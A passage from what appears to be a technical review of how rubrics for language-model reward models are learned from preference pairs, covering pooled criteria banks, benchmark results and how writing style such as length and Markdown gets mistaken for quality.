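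The results are also mixed. Rubric-RM-8B's 12.4-point gain over the untrained model is an average over ten test sets, and two of them, both from the benchmark RewardBench 2, account for more than half of it. One tests precise instruction-following, where the score rose from 8.1 to 34.4, and the other tests whether an answer stays on topic, where it rose from 44.0 to 82.2. The average gain on the other eight is 7.4 points. On the chat portion of RM-Bench, which was built to test whether style misleads a judge, the score rose only from 63.9 to 65.7. The "hard rules" copied from the prompt help most with following explicit instructions, so gains there are weak evidence of how well the generator learned from the pairs.

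*CDRRM* reports a score of 62.2% for Rubric-RM-8B on the full RM-Bench and 86.1% for its own 8-billion-parameter system with an untrained judge. The CDRRM generator learned from only 3,000 pairs, so seeing the answers may matter more than having many pairs to average over. The comparison is rough because the teacher models and settings also differ.

A direct test would train the same generator on rubrics from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, show it only the prompt, keep the judge fixed, and count how often criteria about irrelevant features appear. Good results on one kind of task wouldn't show that the generator works on others. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a generator trained on preferences over research reports, from a dataset of 5,651 queries, and calls for broader evaluations, including other subject areas and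 report formats, to find out how well such generators transfer.

### Other answers and similar prompts

If the objection is right, a rubric written from one pair should do worse on answers that the generator never saw. QUBRIC comes closest to checking this on the same prompt, by applying pair-derived criteria to four answers sampled from the policy. For a prompt about an Olympic powerlifter with a high testosterone reading, 10 of the 13 criteria passed some answers and failed others. In two other cases, 5 of 7 and 7 of 9 criteria did so. When a model had narrowed the same prompts without key points, none of the 16 criteria separated the answers, often because they referred to a guideline or an email that the policy couldn't see.

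However, a criterion can separate two answers without ranking them correctly. In the powerlifter case, the first answer passed the criterion about natural causes and failed the one about outside sources of the hormone, while the second did the reverse. Both criteria count as successes on this measure, yet they rank the answers in opposite orders, and nobody supplied an independent ranking to show which order is right.

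Training results give indirect evidence that some criteria transfer to other answers. QUBRIC uses criteria from a contrast to score eight new answers per prompt, and if those criteria were mostly accidents, the policy shouldn't improve much. Zhang and colleagues also tested criteria written from the teacher's answer alone, a comparison that OpenRubrics and CDRRM lack. Without the contrast, the score on Arena-Hard fell from 76.5 to 71.1 for difficult prompts and from 58.9 to 53.9 for creative writing, while scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed. This is probably the best evidence so far that a contrast adds something useful, though it doesn't show which criteria helped.

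Transfer to other prompts looks more doubtful. When the researchers trained on the original, open-ended prompts, two-thirds of the criteria in a sample checked for specific facts. Training reward ended about 0.3 above validation reward, which declined. With rewritten prompts, 38% of the criteria checked for specific facts and the gap was 0.07. The researchers interpreted the larger gap as overfitting by the policy. Since the prompts changed along with the criteria, the comparison can't establish that specific criteria caused the larger gap.

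*PReMISE* (2026) proposes a more direct measure of how broadly a rubric applies. It takes how widely the criteria apply to prompts in the dataset they came from and subtracts how widely they apply to prompts in a different dataset. A large gap means that the rubric is tied to its source. But a criterion like "maintain a consistent tone" applies to nearly every prompt, so it would have almost no gap even if it ranked answers poorly.

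Some evidence also suggests that a second comparison helps. Yang and colleagues tested their method on RM-Bench with and without an additional pair of alternative answers. In the harder conditions, they kept the correct answer short and gave the rejected one more detail or formatting. Accuracy generally fell in these conditions, but the version with the additional pair did better than the version without it in every domain. This is evidence about style more than about narrow wording, and the additional answers were synthetic.

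The main experiments in OpenRubrics, C2 and QUBRIC don't include the simplest test, which is to write a rubric from one labelled pair and measure how well it ranks other labelled answers to the same prompt, then answers to similar prompts. Data for the same-prompt test already exist. For their UltraFeedback pairs, Liu and colleagues used only the highest-rated and lowest-rated answer to each prompt. The answers in between also have ratings, and the generator never received them.

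## Learning criteria from many pairs

A preference dataset holds thousands of pairs, so a developer can test a criterion suggested by one pair against the others. In the 68 °F example, the greeting and the subtraction of 32 explained the label equally well. Over a few hundred temperature conversions, answers that skip the subtraction should lose almost every time, while greetings should appear about as often in losing answers as in winning ones. By the arithmetic in the previous section, even ten pairs would eliminate most such coincidences.

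### Principles that explain a whole dataset

Findeis and colleagues gave an early version of this idea in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). A constitution, in this field, is a list of written principles that a language model follows when it judges answers. Normally people write the principles and the model derives preferences from them. The inverse problem starts with the preferences and looks for principles that would reproduce them. If p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that a model M assigns when it follows constitution c, the task is to choose c so as to maximise

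agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match, and n is the maximum number of principles. Without this limit, a list could reach high agreement by including a separate principle for every pair.

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads the pairs and proposes principles that might explain the labels.
2. An embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, groups the proposals into clusters.
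3. The system keeps one principle from each cluster.
4. It tests the remaining principles against the preference data.
5. It keeps the principles that did well, and these form the constitution.

The criterion "States 20 °C" would fail the test because it has no bearing on most other pairs. The greeting would stay if the annotators consistently liked friendly answers, and it should, because Findeis and colleagues want a constitution that helps people understand the annotators' preferences, including their biases. But an accurate account of how people labelled a dataset isn't necessarily a good standard for grading new answers.

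*Auto-Rubric* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) aims to extract general criteria from only a few pairs. According to *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026), Auto-Rubric refines a pool of candidate criteria without training any model, then compresses it into a small core set. It chooses this set by maximising the coding rate, a quantity from information theory that roughly measures how varied the criteria's content is. The core set is fixed, and Sun and colleagues point out that a new subject area needs a new round of extraction.

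*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to image generation and editing but makes much less use of the other pairs. A model that reads both images and text writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair. The system filters the rubrics for consistency, revises those that fail, and discards any that keep failing. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one per task. The stated objective is to find the criteria that get the most pairs right, but the procedure checks each rubric only against the pair it came from. Merging may still help, since the model can identify criteria that recur across pairs. The merged rubrics raised agreement with human labels by 1.7 to 6.3 points across three judges and four benchmarks, but these gains don't show how many narrow criteria remained after the merge.

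### A shared bank with learned weights

Sun and colleagues make much more use of the other pairs. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, builds a shared bank of criteria from about 36,600 pairs in HelpSteer3, a public dataset with human preference labels. GPT-OSS-120B generates two to six criteria for each pair, and the system merges near-duplicates, leaving about a thousand criteria.

To compare answers a and b on criterion i, a judge looks at both, passes or fails each one, and also names the better of the two. The difference in passes contributes −1, 0 or 1, and the named winner adds or subtracts 0.25. The result, zᵢ, therefore lies between −1.25 and 1.25, with positive values favouring a. The overall margin is

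F(x, a, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

Here αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to prompt x. A small network, the selector, computes it from the words and two-word phrases in the prompt and sets most values to exactly zero. The weight wᵢ is the same for every prompt and can't be negative. If F is positive, a wins.

Suppose the selector gives the subtraction criterion and the greeting criterion a relevance of 0.5 each for a question about 50 °F. The correct answer scores higher on subtraction (z = 1.25) and lower on the greeting (z = −1.25). With equal weights of 1, the two cancel out and F is 0. If learning from other pairs has reduced the greeting's weight to 0.2, F becomes 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5, and the correct answer wins.

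Training adjusts the selector and the weights together to reduce the average of log(1 + e^(−F)) over the pairs. This penalty is large when the rejected answer wins and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. A second penalty discourages the selector from picking near-duplicates, which would count the same difference twice. Training runs for three rounds, with these steps:

1. Fit the selector and the weights to the pairs.
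2. Prune the bank. A criterion stays if it has enough weight, if the selector picks it often enough, or if it covers enough of the hard pairs. The system then removes near-duplicates from what is left.
3. Find the pairs with F of 0.2 or less, which the bank ranks wrongly or only just gets right. Sun and colleagues call them support pairs, after the borderline cases that fix the dividing line in a classical method called a support vector machine.
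4. Invent near misses. A model receives the prompt and the chosen answer and writes a plausible answer that is worse in at least one substantive way. From this, the original rejected answer and any alternatives in the dataset, the system takes the one with the smallest margin.
5. Write new criteria from these hard pairs and add them to the bank for the next round.

The last round stops after pruning. In converting 68 °F to Celsius, a near miss might subtract 32 and then multiply by 9/5, which gives 64.8 °C. This answer would pass the criterion "subtracts 32", so the bank would need another about the multiplication. One weakness is that no person checks whether an invented answer is worse. A model that tries to write a subtly inferior answer may sometimes write an equally good one, and choosing the answer with the smallest margin makes such failures more likely to enter training.

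With this bank, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human label on 82.8% of the pairs in RubricBench, the set of deliberately hard comparisons, nearly matching the 83.1% it reached with human-written rubrics. Sun and colleagues also changed one component at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 |
| Without invented near misses | 79.0 |
| New criteria from all pairs, not just hard ones | 77.6 |
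| Proposals based on "what makes a good response" | 73.5 |
| Equal weights for the selected criteria | 64.3 |

Contrast clearly helps, since asking only what makes a good response lowers the score by 9.3 points, though the result is still far above the 59.0% from rubrics that the judge writes for itself. Weighting the same selected criteria equally lowers the score by twice as much. In a separate test, using only the top criterion for each prompt gave 81.5%, so the other five apparently add a good deal of noise unless the learned weights limit it. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using the whole dataset to learn which criteria to trust, which no single pair could show.

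The method also seems to avoid overfitting to its training pairs as a group. The gap between the average margins on training and held-out pairs fell from 0.144 to 0.039 over the three rounds. Some individual criteria are still extremely narrow. One criterion in the top tenth by weight requires the formula 6p²(1 − p)², the chance of exactly two hits in four shots. It may have survived because the selector picks it only for that kind of problem, so it is never tested on other pairs.

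### Other judges and other tasks

A bank that worked only with the judge used in training would be of limited use. Sun and colleagues therefore froze theirs and tried it with five judges, including the original one:

| Judge | Shared bank (%) | No rubric (%) | Self-written rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (used in training) | 82.8 | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 82.4 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
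| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3 | 56.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| Average | 80.6 | 57.4 | 57.3 |

Excluding the judge used in training barely changes the result. The other four average 80.1%, compared with 57.9% without a rubric, so the criteria evidently don't depend on how one model interprets them. But all five judges worked on the same RubricBench pairs, so the test covers transfer across judges and not across tasks.

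The results on other tasks are weaker. Over the sections of three general reward-model benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% with no rubric, but accuracy on some sections changed a lot, in both directions. The bank raised accuracy from 67.5% to 81.9% on precise instruction-following and lowered it from 91.4% to 82.8% and from 83.3% to 72.4% on the two safety sections. The judge already did well, so there was less room for improvement than on RubricBench, but a bank of generally valid criteria shouldn't make a judge worse at safety.

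### Criteria that have to survive stronger answers

Pooling pairs doesn't help much if all the losing answers make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues address this by producing harder losing answers as the criteria improve. They start with a small set of questions with expert answers, typically eight, and have a small model write four candidate answers to each. They assume the expert's answer is better than the candidates, so nobody has to label preferences.

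The system stores criteria in a memory, sorted into categories, and gives each criterion r a reward:

reward(r) = average over candidates o of [v(o*, r) − v(o, r)] − σ(r)

Here v is the judge's score between 0 and 1 for how well an answer meets the criterion, o* is the expert's answer, and σ measures how much the score varies when the judge repeats its assessment. A criterion that the expert's answer passes and every candidate fails gets a reward close to 1. When the same criterion comes up for another question, the system updates the criterion's reward. When the generator writes a new rubric, it receives the best criteria from every category, so one successful category can't keep the others from being included.

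In the first phase, a single pass through the eight questions, the generator compares the candidates with the expert's answer. In the second phase it uses only the candidates and the memory, because most questions have no expert answer. Accuracy on medical questions rose quickly but erratically in the first phase. On GovReport, a set of US government reports to be summarised, it stayed below 50%, worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues attribute these problems to contrastive criteria, which they describe as "often highly case-specific". Accuracy kept rising in the second phase, although the additional rounds of tuning may account for part of the increase.

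One of their cases shows a criterion becoming more general. At the end of the first phase, the memory contained a rule against too much detail on funding figures for individual components, with a reward of 0.167. By iteration 20, it had become a rule against specific numbers or examples that aren't in the source report, with a reward of 0.500. For a new report about medical supply chains, the older memory led to a criterion about trade statistics with 50% preference accuracy, while the general rule reached 75%. But their explanation for the improvement is that the candidate's many figures distract from the main findings, and the case doesn't show that those figures were missing from the source. The general rule may therefore have worked for some reason other than penalizing unsupported details.

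The adversarial part begins once the rewards level off. Xu and colleagues train a policy on the current rubrics and use its answers as the new candidates. These answers satisfy the known criteria, so any remaining differences from the expert's answer suggest a criterion missing from the memory. In one medical case, a man has had signs of a stroke for five hours and scans suggest a blockage in a large vessel. The expert recommends removing the clot mechanically and explains why a clot-dissolving drug is less suitable by then. The stronger candidate is detailed and plausible but emphasizes this comparison less, so the memory gains a criterion requiring answers to justify their treatment against the alternatives.

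Policies trained with the resulting rubrics improved on medical questions and much less on summaries. The figures give how often each policy's answer beat the untrained model's, according to a separate judge with access to the expert answer:

| Rubrics used for training | Medical questions (%) | Government reports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 49.6 | – |
| Written from a few contrasting examples | 51.2 | 48.9 |
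| Memory | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| Memory and adversarial answers | 60.6 | 52.9 |

The memory can also reinforce the wrong rules. Before the adversarial round, its medical entries included rules against markdown formatting and in favour of a single paragraph, in a category with rewards of up to 1.000. If all the expert answers share a format, testing a format rule on more of them will make the rule look better whether or not the format improves the answers.

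### Pairs as the test instead of the source

In the methods so far, the generator sees winning and losing answers at some point while it writes criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv and colleagues use pairs only to grade the rubrics. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority vote set the label. The generator reads only the research question and writes several rubrics. A judge scores both reports with each rubric, and the rubric gets +1 if the preferred report scores higher and −1 otherwise. Training then makes the generator more likely to write the kinds of rubric that got +1.

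This resembles a consistency filter, but the generator can't fit the rubric to answers it hasn't seen. It could write a criterion that matches a peculiarity of one report only by chance. Two smaller parts of the reward are another model's rating of the rubric's quality and a penalty for invalid formatting.

On held-out questions, rubrics from the trained Qwen3-30B-A3B model identified the preferred report 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% before training and 59.6% after training the same model to imitate GPT-5's rubrics. Training on the preference reward without the other model's judgment gave 64.8%. The test set has roughly 565 pairs, so the difference between 64.8% and 65.7% is about five pairs and could easily be chance. The gain over the untrained model is about 40 pairs.

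Two experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of comparisons, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. A good rubric could match the majority label more often than that, because a majority label is more reliable than a single expert's opinion. The rubrics were also useful for training. A research agent scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench before training, 43.4 after training with rubrics from GPT-5, and 49.3 with rubrics from the trained generator.

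Like the consistency filter, the preference reward applies to the whole rubric at once, so only repetition over thousands of questions can separate a useless criterion from a decisive one in the same rubric. The reward also cannot distinguish a sound criterion from a taste that many of the experts share.

### How widely pooled criteria apply

*PReMISE* compares several of these approaches on the same data. Its own method extracts 5 to 15 criteria from each of 1,000 pairs and repeatedly merges those that measure the same thing. On UltraFeedback, merging reduced 3,151 candidates to 711. Of these, 40 were each supported by at least ten candidates, and the final rubric contains 20 criteria. The ranking favours criteria drawn from many pairs.

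How often a criterion separates the two answers turned out to be a poor guide to its quality. Length, for example, separates the answers in many pairs, but the longer answer may win only about half of them. The researchers therefore added a check on direction, which keeps a criterion only if the chosen answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of the relevant pairs. This raised the judge's accuracy on separate test pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%. Because the check selects from the same criteria without rewording them, the gain is unusually direct evidence that other pairs can be used to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

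The audit also includes AgentEval, which writes criteria from a task description and uses no preference pairs. The third column gives the average share of a rubric's criteria that apply to an UltraFeedback prompt. The fourth gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often criteria apply inside and outside their source dataset. "Independent dimensions" estimates how many different things the criteria measure, so twenty criteria that all tracked thoroughness would count as about one. Accuracy is an average over four datasets and three judges.

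| Rubric | Criteria | Applicable inside source (%) | Inside minus outside (points) | Independent dimensions | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 4 | 63 | −4.6 | 4 | 67.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3 | +2 | 10 | 68.7 |
| AgentEval | 4 | 82 | −5.9 | 3 | 68.2 |
| PReMISE, chosen by frequency | 20 | 58 | +7.5 | 15 | 65.0 |
| PReMISE, with check on direction | 20 | 34 | +8 | 11 | 68.6 |

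The researchers count a positive gap as a merit because it suggests that the rubric captured something distinctive about its source. The gap is a drawback for anyone who wants to reuse the rubric elsewhere, though a fairly small one here, since the criteria chosen by frequency applied to 58% of cases inside UltraFeedback and about 50% outside.

Auto-Rubric has the highest average accuracy, even though fewer than one of its twenty criteria applies to a typical UltraFeedback prompt. AgentEval scores within half a point of it without learning from any pairs. Most of the accuracy probably comes from the judge's own ability to pick the better answer, with the rubric making a modest difference. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, even the improved *PReMISE* rubric did worse than no rubric. The figures give little evidence that a general rubric learned from many pairs works better than a sensible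 one written without them.

### What a common list leaves out

A criterion that works across many prompts usually has to leave out some detail about each one. The shared bank of Sun and colleagues had almost the same overall accuracy as human-written rubrics, but their results differed on many pairs. Both were right on 798 of the 1,147 RubricBench pairs, only the bank on 152, only the human rubrics on 155, and neither on 42.

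Some of the bank's mistakes come from overlooking what the request calls for. One user asked for a polished version of a personal statement for graduate school. The bank scored a neat list of suggestions higher than the rewritten text, because it had criteria for structure and coherence but none for whether the answer had done the task. Another user pasted 29 numbers with no explanation, and the bank scored a confident calculation higher than a question about what the numbers meant. A person writing a rubric for either prompt would probably start with what the request calls for.

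However, general criteria sometimes do better. When a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet, the human rubric gave credit for completeness, and a long reply with unrequested topics scored higher. Under the bank's criteria about keeping to the request, the short reply scored higher, and the labellers also preferred it.

The bank contains detailed criteria, but the selector hardly uses them. Its 186 criteria for code and for science and maths account for 34 of the 45,693 selections the paper reports on RubricBench, although the benchmark has separate sections for both areas. General criteria and a few about clear refusals account for almost two-thirds of the selections. (The reported total is hard to reconcile with six criteria for each of 1,147 prompts, which would make 6,882.)

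A bigger worry is that the bank may miss distinctions that are rare but serious. On RubricBench's safety pairs, it reached 83.8% and human rubrics 92.5%. The percentages suggest a set of about 80 pairs, so the difference is only about seven pairs, but the bank also lost on the other two safety tests. HelpSteer3 has few pairs in which a refusal decides the outcome, and only 33 of the bank's 1,024 criteria concern safety.

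More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because these methods reward a criterion for the number of pairs it explains. A missing warning about a dangerous drug combination might matter in one conversation in a thousand, so training would reward a criterion for it less than one about bullet points. *PReMISE* explicitly excludes safety floors and other rules that should override ordinary preferences from its scope, so developers who need such rules have to get them elsewhere.

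## How writing style gets taken for quality

Pooling pairs removes accidental differences but does much less to remove differences in writing style, because preferred responses often differ in style from rejected ones in the same way throughout a dataset. For example, labellers may like long answers, or the model that gets more facts right may also be the one that uses headings.

### What a generator notices first

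Anyone can see that one answer is longer than another or has more bold type without knowing the subject, but spotting a factual error usually takes some knowledge of it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures features like length and bold type by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until somebody looks. The first answer correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement". The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model gave them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered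 the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

Suppose a labeller also picks the third answer over the first. A generator with enough knowledge of physics might detect that the label is wrong, but its instructions don't allow for that conclusion. For OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues told the generator to find every concrete reason why the chosen response "is superior". Sun and colleagues asked for criteria that the preferred answer satisfies better than the other, and listed format and style among the permitted kinds. A generator could comply by writing the criterion "explains the wider significance of the idea", which sounds sensible but rewards the wrong answer. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns more generally that criteria drawn from chosen and rejected examples can inherit "preference-direction artifacts".

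Sun and colleagues had a baseline model write rubrics from the prompt alone, and told it not to reward verbosity, polished formatting or stylistic flourish unless the prompt explicitly required them. The condensed instructions they publish for the pair-based method don't include this rule.

Models also often favour style when they write rubrics without a preference pair. Chen and colleagues, summarising the RubricBench results, write that model-written rubrics tend to focus on format and length and neglect unstated requirements, such as whether the task is feasible. A pair can make this worse, because the label seems to confirm whatever the model noticed first.

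A researcher could test for this kind of rationalisation by swapping the labels, so that the losing answer is marked as the winner, and asking the generator for criteria again. In the 68 °F example, a generator that had written "opens with a greeting" could as easily write "gets straight to the point", but it would struggle to find an opposite of "subtracts 32 before multiplying" that sounds reasonable. If a criterion and its opposite sound equally reasonable, as with "thorough" and "concise", the generator probably based the criterion mostly on the label. The criterion could still be right, since some users do want a concise answer, but the pair gives little reason to believe it.

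### A house style that travels with the label

In many preference pairs, the two answers come from different models, which tend to differ in layout and tone. Liu, Yao and colleagues note that benchmark builders often save money by taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well on these benchmarks by detecting the strong model's style.

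OpenRubrics has a similar weakness in its science and medical data, where reward models picked the best and worst of several answers. Each answer came from a different model in the Qwen-3, Llama-3.1 or Gemma-3 family. If one family tends to win and to use headings, headings will be associated with winning. The risk is smaller in the instruction-following data because a program checks each requirement, and only answers that meet all of them count as chosen. The chosen and rejected answers can still differ in style, though.

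Style can travel with the label even if every label is correct. Suppose one model always uses headings and is right 70% of the time, while another never uses them and is right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. Where exactly one of them is right, the answer with headings wins in

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 70%

of pairs. The labeller in this example ignores headings completely.

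When reward models supply the labels, the labels also reflect the models' own preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and answer length on the benchmark RewardBench 2. (A rank correlation is 0 when longer answers don't tend to score higher and 1 when ranking by length and ranking by reward give the same order.) Longer answers may contain more useful content, so these correlations don't prove bias. But the correlation is evidently hard to remove, since a correction meant to reduce it in one model raised it from 0.37 to 0.44.

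### What labellers respond to

People also choose longer answers more often. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier studies that found longer answers over-represented among the chosen ones and length to be a dominant style factor in large-scale public voting. Because the answers also differed in content, these findings don't show how much people cared about length itself.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with identical content but different formatting. Four of five judge models strongly preferred answers with Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, those four chose the Markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

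With only 60 human judgements, 57% is about one standard error above an even split, so these annotators may have had no preference for Markdown. That suggests labels from models carry more formatting bias than labels from people. However, the annotators compared two versions of the same content. Someone comparing two different answers to an unfamiliar medical question can't easily check the facts and may rely more on presentation.

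A judge's bias toward Markdown also weakens the consistency filter. If the chosen answer has better formatting, a judge with this bias will tend to reproduce the label and pass the rubric.

Rubrics meant to reflect expert opinion can also include a model's preferences. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) grades machine-written literature surveys in ten academic fields and describes its criterion weights as aligned with expert preferences. But it fits those weights to the preferences of Gemini-3-Pro, which compared pairs of surveys in both orders. This guards against a preference for whichever survey comes first, but not against a preference for stylistic features such as tables. Guo and colleagues therefore compared their results with judgements from 30 PhD-level experts, a check that most rubric datasets lack.

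### Why more pairs don't solve this

Suppose the better-formatted answer wins 70 of 100 pairs. If formatting had nothing to do with winning, the expected number would be 50, with a standard error of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

Seventy wins in 100 pairs is therefore four standard errors above chance. A result at least that high would occur by luck about once in 25,000 tries, so a pooled method would probably keep the formatting criterion. More data at the same win rate only makes the evidence look stronger. Seven wins in 10 pairs is 1.3 standard errors above chance, and 700 in 1,000 is 12.6.

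The calculation shows that formatted answers win more often, but not why. With the two models in the earlier example, a labeller who looks only at correctness would produce this result. So would a labeller who picks the answer with headings 70% of the time, whatever it says. The 30 pairs in which only the plain answer is right can separate these explanations. The first labeller would never pick the answer with headings in those pairs, while the second would pick it in about 21 of them.

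Learned weights, as in the shared bank of Sun and colleagues, use this information to some extent. If a correctness criterion explains all the labels, the formatting criterion has nothing left to explain, and its weight should fall. But this works only if the judge can tell which answer is correct. When the judge misses the error, formatting is still the best available predictor, so training gives it weight.

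The bank shows clear signs of this. Of its 159 criteria for code, 118 concern format. Sun and colleagues explain that preferences in the code data often depended on whether the answer put the program in a properly marked code block, and one of the most heavily weighted criteria checks for such a block. Another, for chat, requires a follow-up question or an invitation to continue the conversation, much like the offer of help in the invented temperature rubric.

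They describe the bank as "biased toward presentation", and report that neatly formatted code that doesn't work can beat working code that is presented less well. General criteria for structure and coherence are more likely to be the main cause than the format criteria for code, because the selector hardly ever picks the format criteria on RubricBench.

Deleting every criterion that mentions style wouldn't remove all of the bias either, because a policy can learn to write longer answers from a rubric that is entirely about content. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when another group trained a policy with rubrics, criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of them. Criteria requiring something to be absent showed no such link with length. An extra paragraph is another chance to mention alcohol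 or the maximum dose, and it rarely lowers the score.

### Crossing style with correctness

RM-Bench focuses on pairs in which style and correctness conflict. Liu, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o for both answers to about four-fifths of the prompts, so that the right and wrong answers wouldn't reflect different models' styles. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and picked one right and one wrong, using known solutions and automatic tests. For dangerous requests in the safety section, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

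They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Every version of the right answer meets every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

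As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that judges content should do well in all nine cells. One that relies on length or Markdown will do well on the easy comparisons, where style points to the right answer, and badly on the hard ones, where it points to the wrong one.

In 2024, the best reward model overall was close to that second description, scoring 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The table lists it alongside more recent results from Sun and colleagues. Rubric-ARM pairs a dedicated model for writing rubrics with another for judging with them. Several of the OpenRubrics researchers helped develop it.

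| System | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-R1-7B | 82.6 | 72.9 | 55.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 72.6 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 93.9 | 91.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-written rubrics | 79.2 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, shared bank | 96.2 | 94.6 | 83.9 |

The accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons was 42 points for the first Skywork model and is 12 for its successor, so strong reward models no longer simply follow style on this test. Written criteria don't guarantee the same resistance to style. Rubric-ARM, which uses much smaller models than GPT-OSS-120B, is still at chance on the hard comparisons. Self-written rubrics lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy at every difficulty level, even though the model was instructed not to reward polish.

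The shared bank did better than no rubric on the hard comparisons despite its bias towards presentation, which counts in favour of pooled criteria. But the gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons stayed at about 12 points, so the gain looks more like a general improvement in accuracy than greater resistance to style.

RM-Bench covers only two features of style, length and Markdown. On RubricBench, where the rejected answer may also sound more confident, Skywork-Reward-V2 got only 61.0% right. Its lower score there is partly due to prompts with unstated requirements and to hidden reasoning errors, but a high RM-Bench score doesn't show that a model judges substance well everywhere. RM-Bench's style control is also imperfect, because the detailed plain-text answers in its chat section average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) when right and 406 when wrong. A preference for longer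 answers would therefore slightly favour the wrong one, even in comparisons meant to be neutral.

*BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test based on real votes. The researchers searched a public collection of human preferences for pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, and kept those in which the human had preferred the shorter answer. A judge that follows style will fail on these pairs, and no model had to rewrite any answers to create them. But the set leaves out every vote for the longer answer, so it can't show how often people follow style themselves.

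### OpenRubrics under style control

Rubric-RM-8B, the reward model trained on OpenRubrics, gives mixed evidence. It scored 65.7 on the chat section of RM-Bench. The best baseline of similar size had 64.2, and two versions of RM-R1 with 14 billion parameters had 71.4 and 73.2. The section has only 129 prompts, so a lead of 1.5 points means little, and a single chat score doesn't separate easy comparisons from hard ones. Liu and colleagues also give a second set of results in which Rubric-RM-8B scored 62.2, below the 64.2 of the same model without the training. (The *CDRRM* comparison lists 62.2 as its score on the full RM-Bench, so that figure may really be a chat score.)

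They also trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on preferences from Rubric-RM. They report AlpacaEval results corrected for length and Arena-Hard results adjusted for length and Markdown. This test also has two sets of Rubric-RM figures, and the table gives both. The other rows come from Viswanathan and colleagues, whose checklist method is in the fourth row.

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
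|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM, one set | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-RM, other set | 56.1 | 56.9 | 38.8 | 50.5 |

The Arena-Hard result is encouraging in both sets. The other trained policies in the table lose between 4 and 6 points when the scorer adjusts for style, while the Rubric-RM policy loses nothing and finishes ahead of them. This may be because the judge is instructed to first settle on a single objective requirement, such as a word limit, and can't use "write clearly" or "use a professional tone" as that requirement. A longer or better-formatted answer is then less likely to make up for breaking a rule. If so, the benefit comes from the hard rules copied from the prompt,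 which don't depend on a preference pair.

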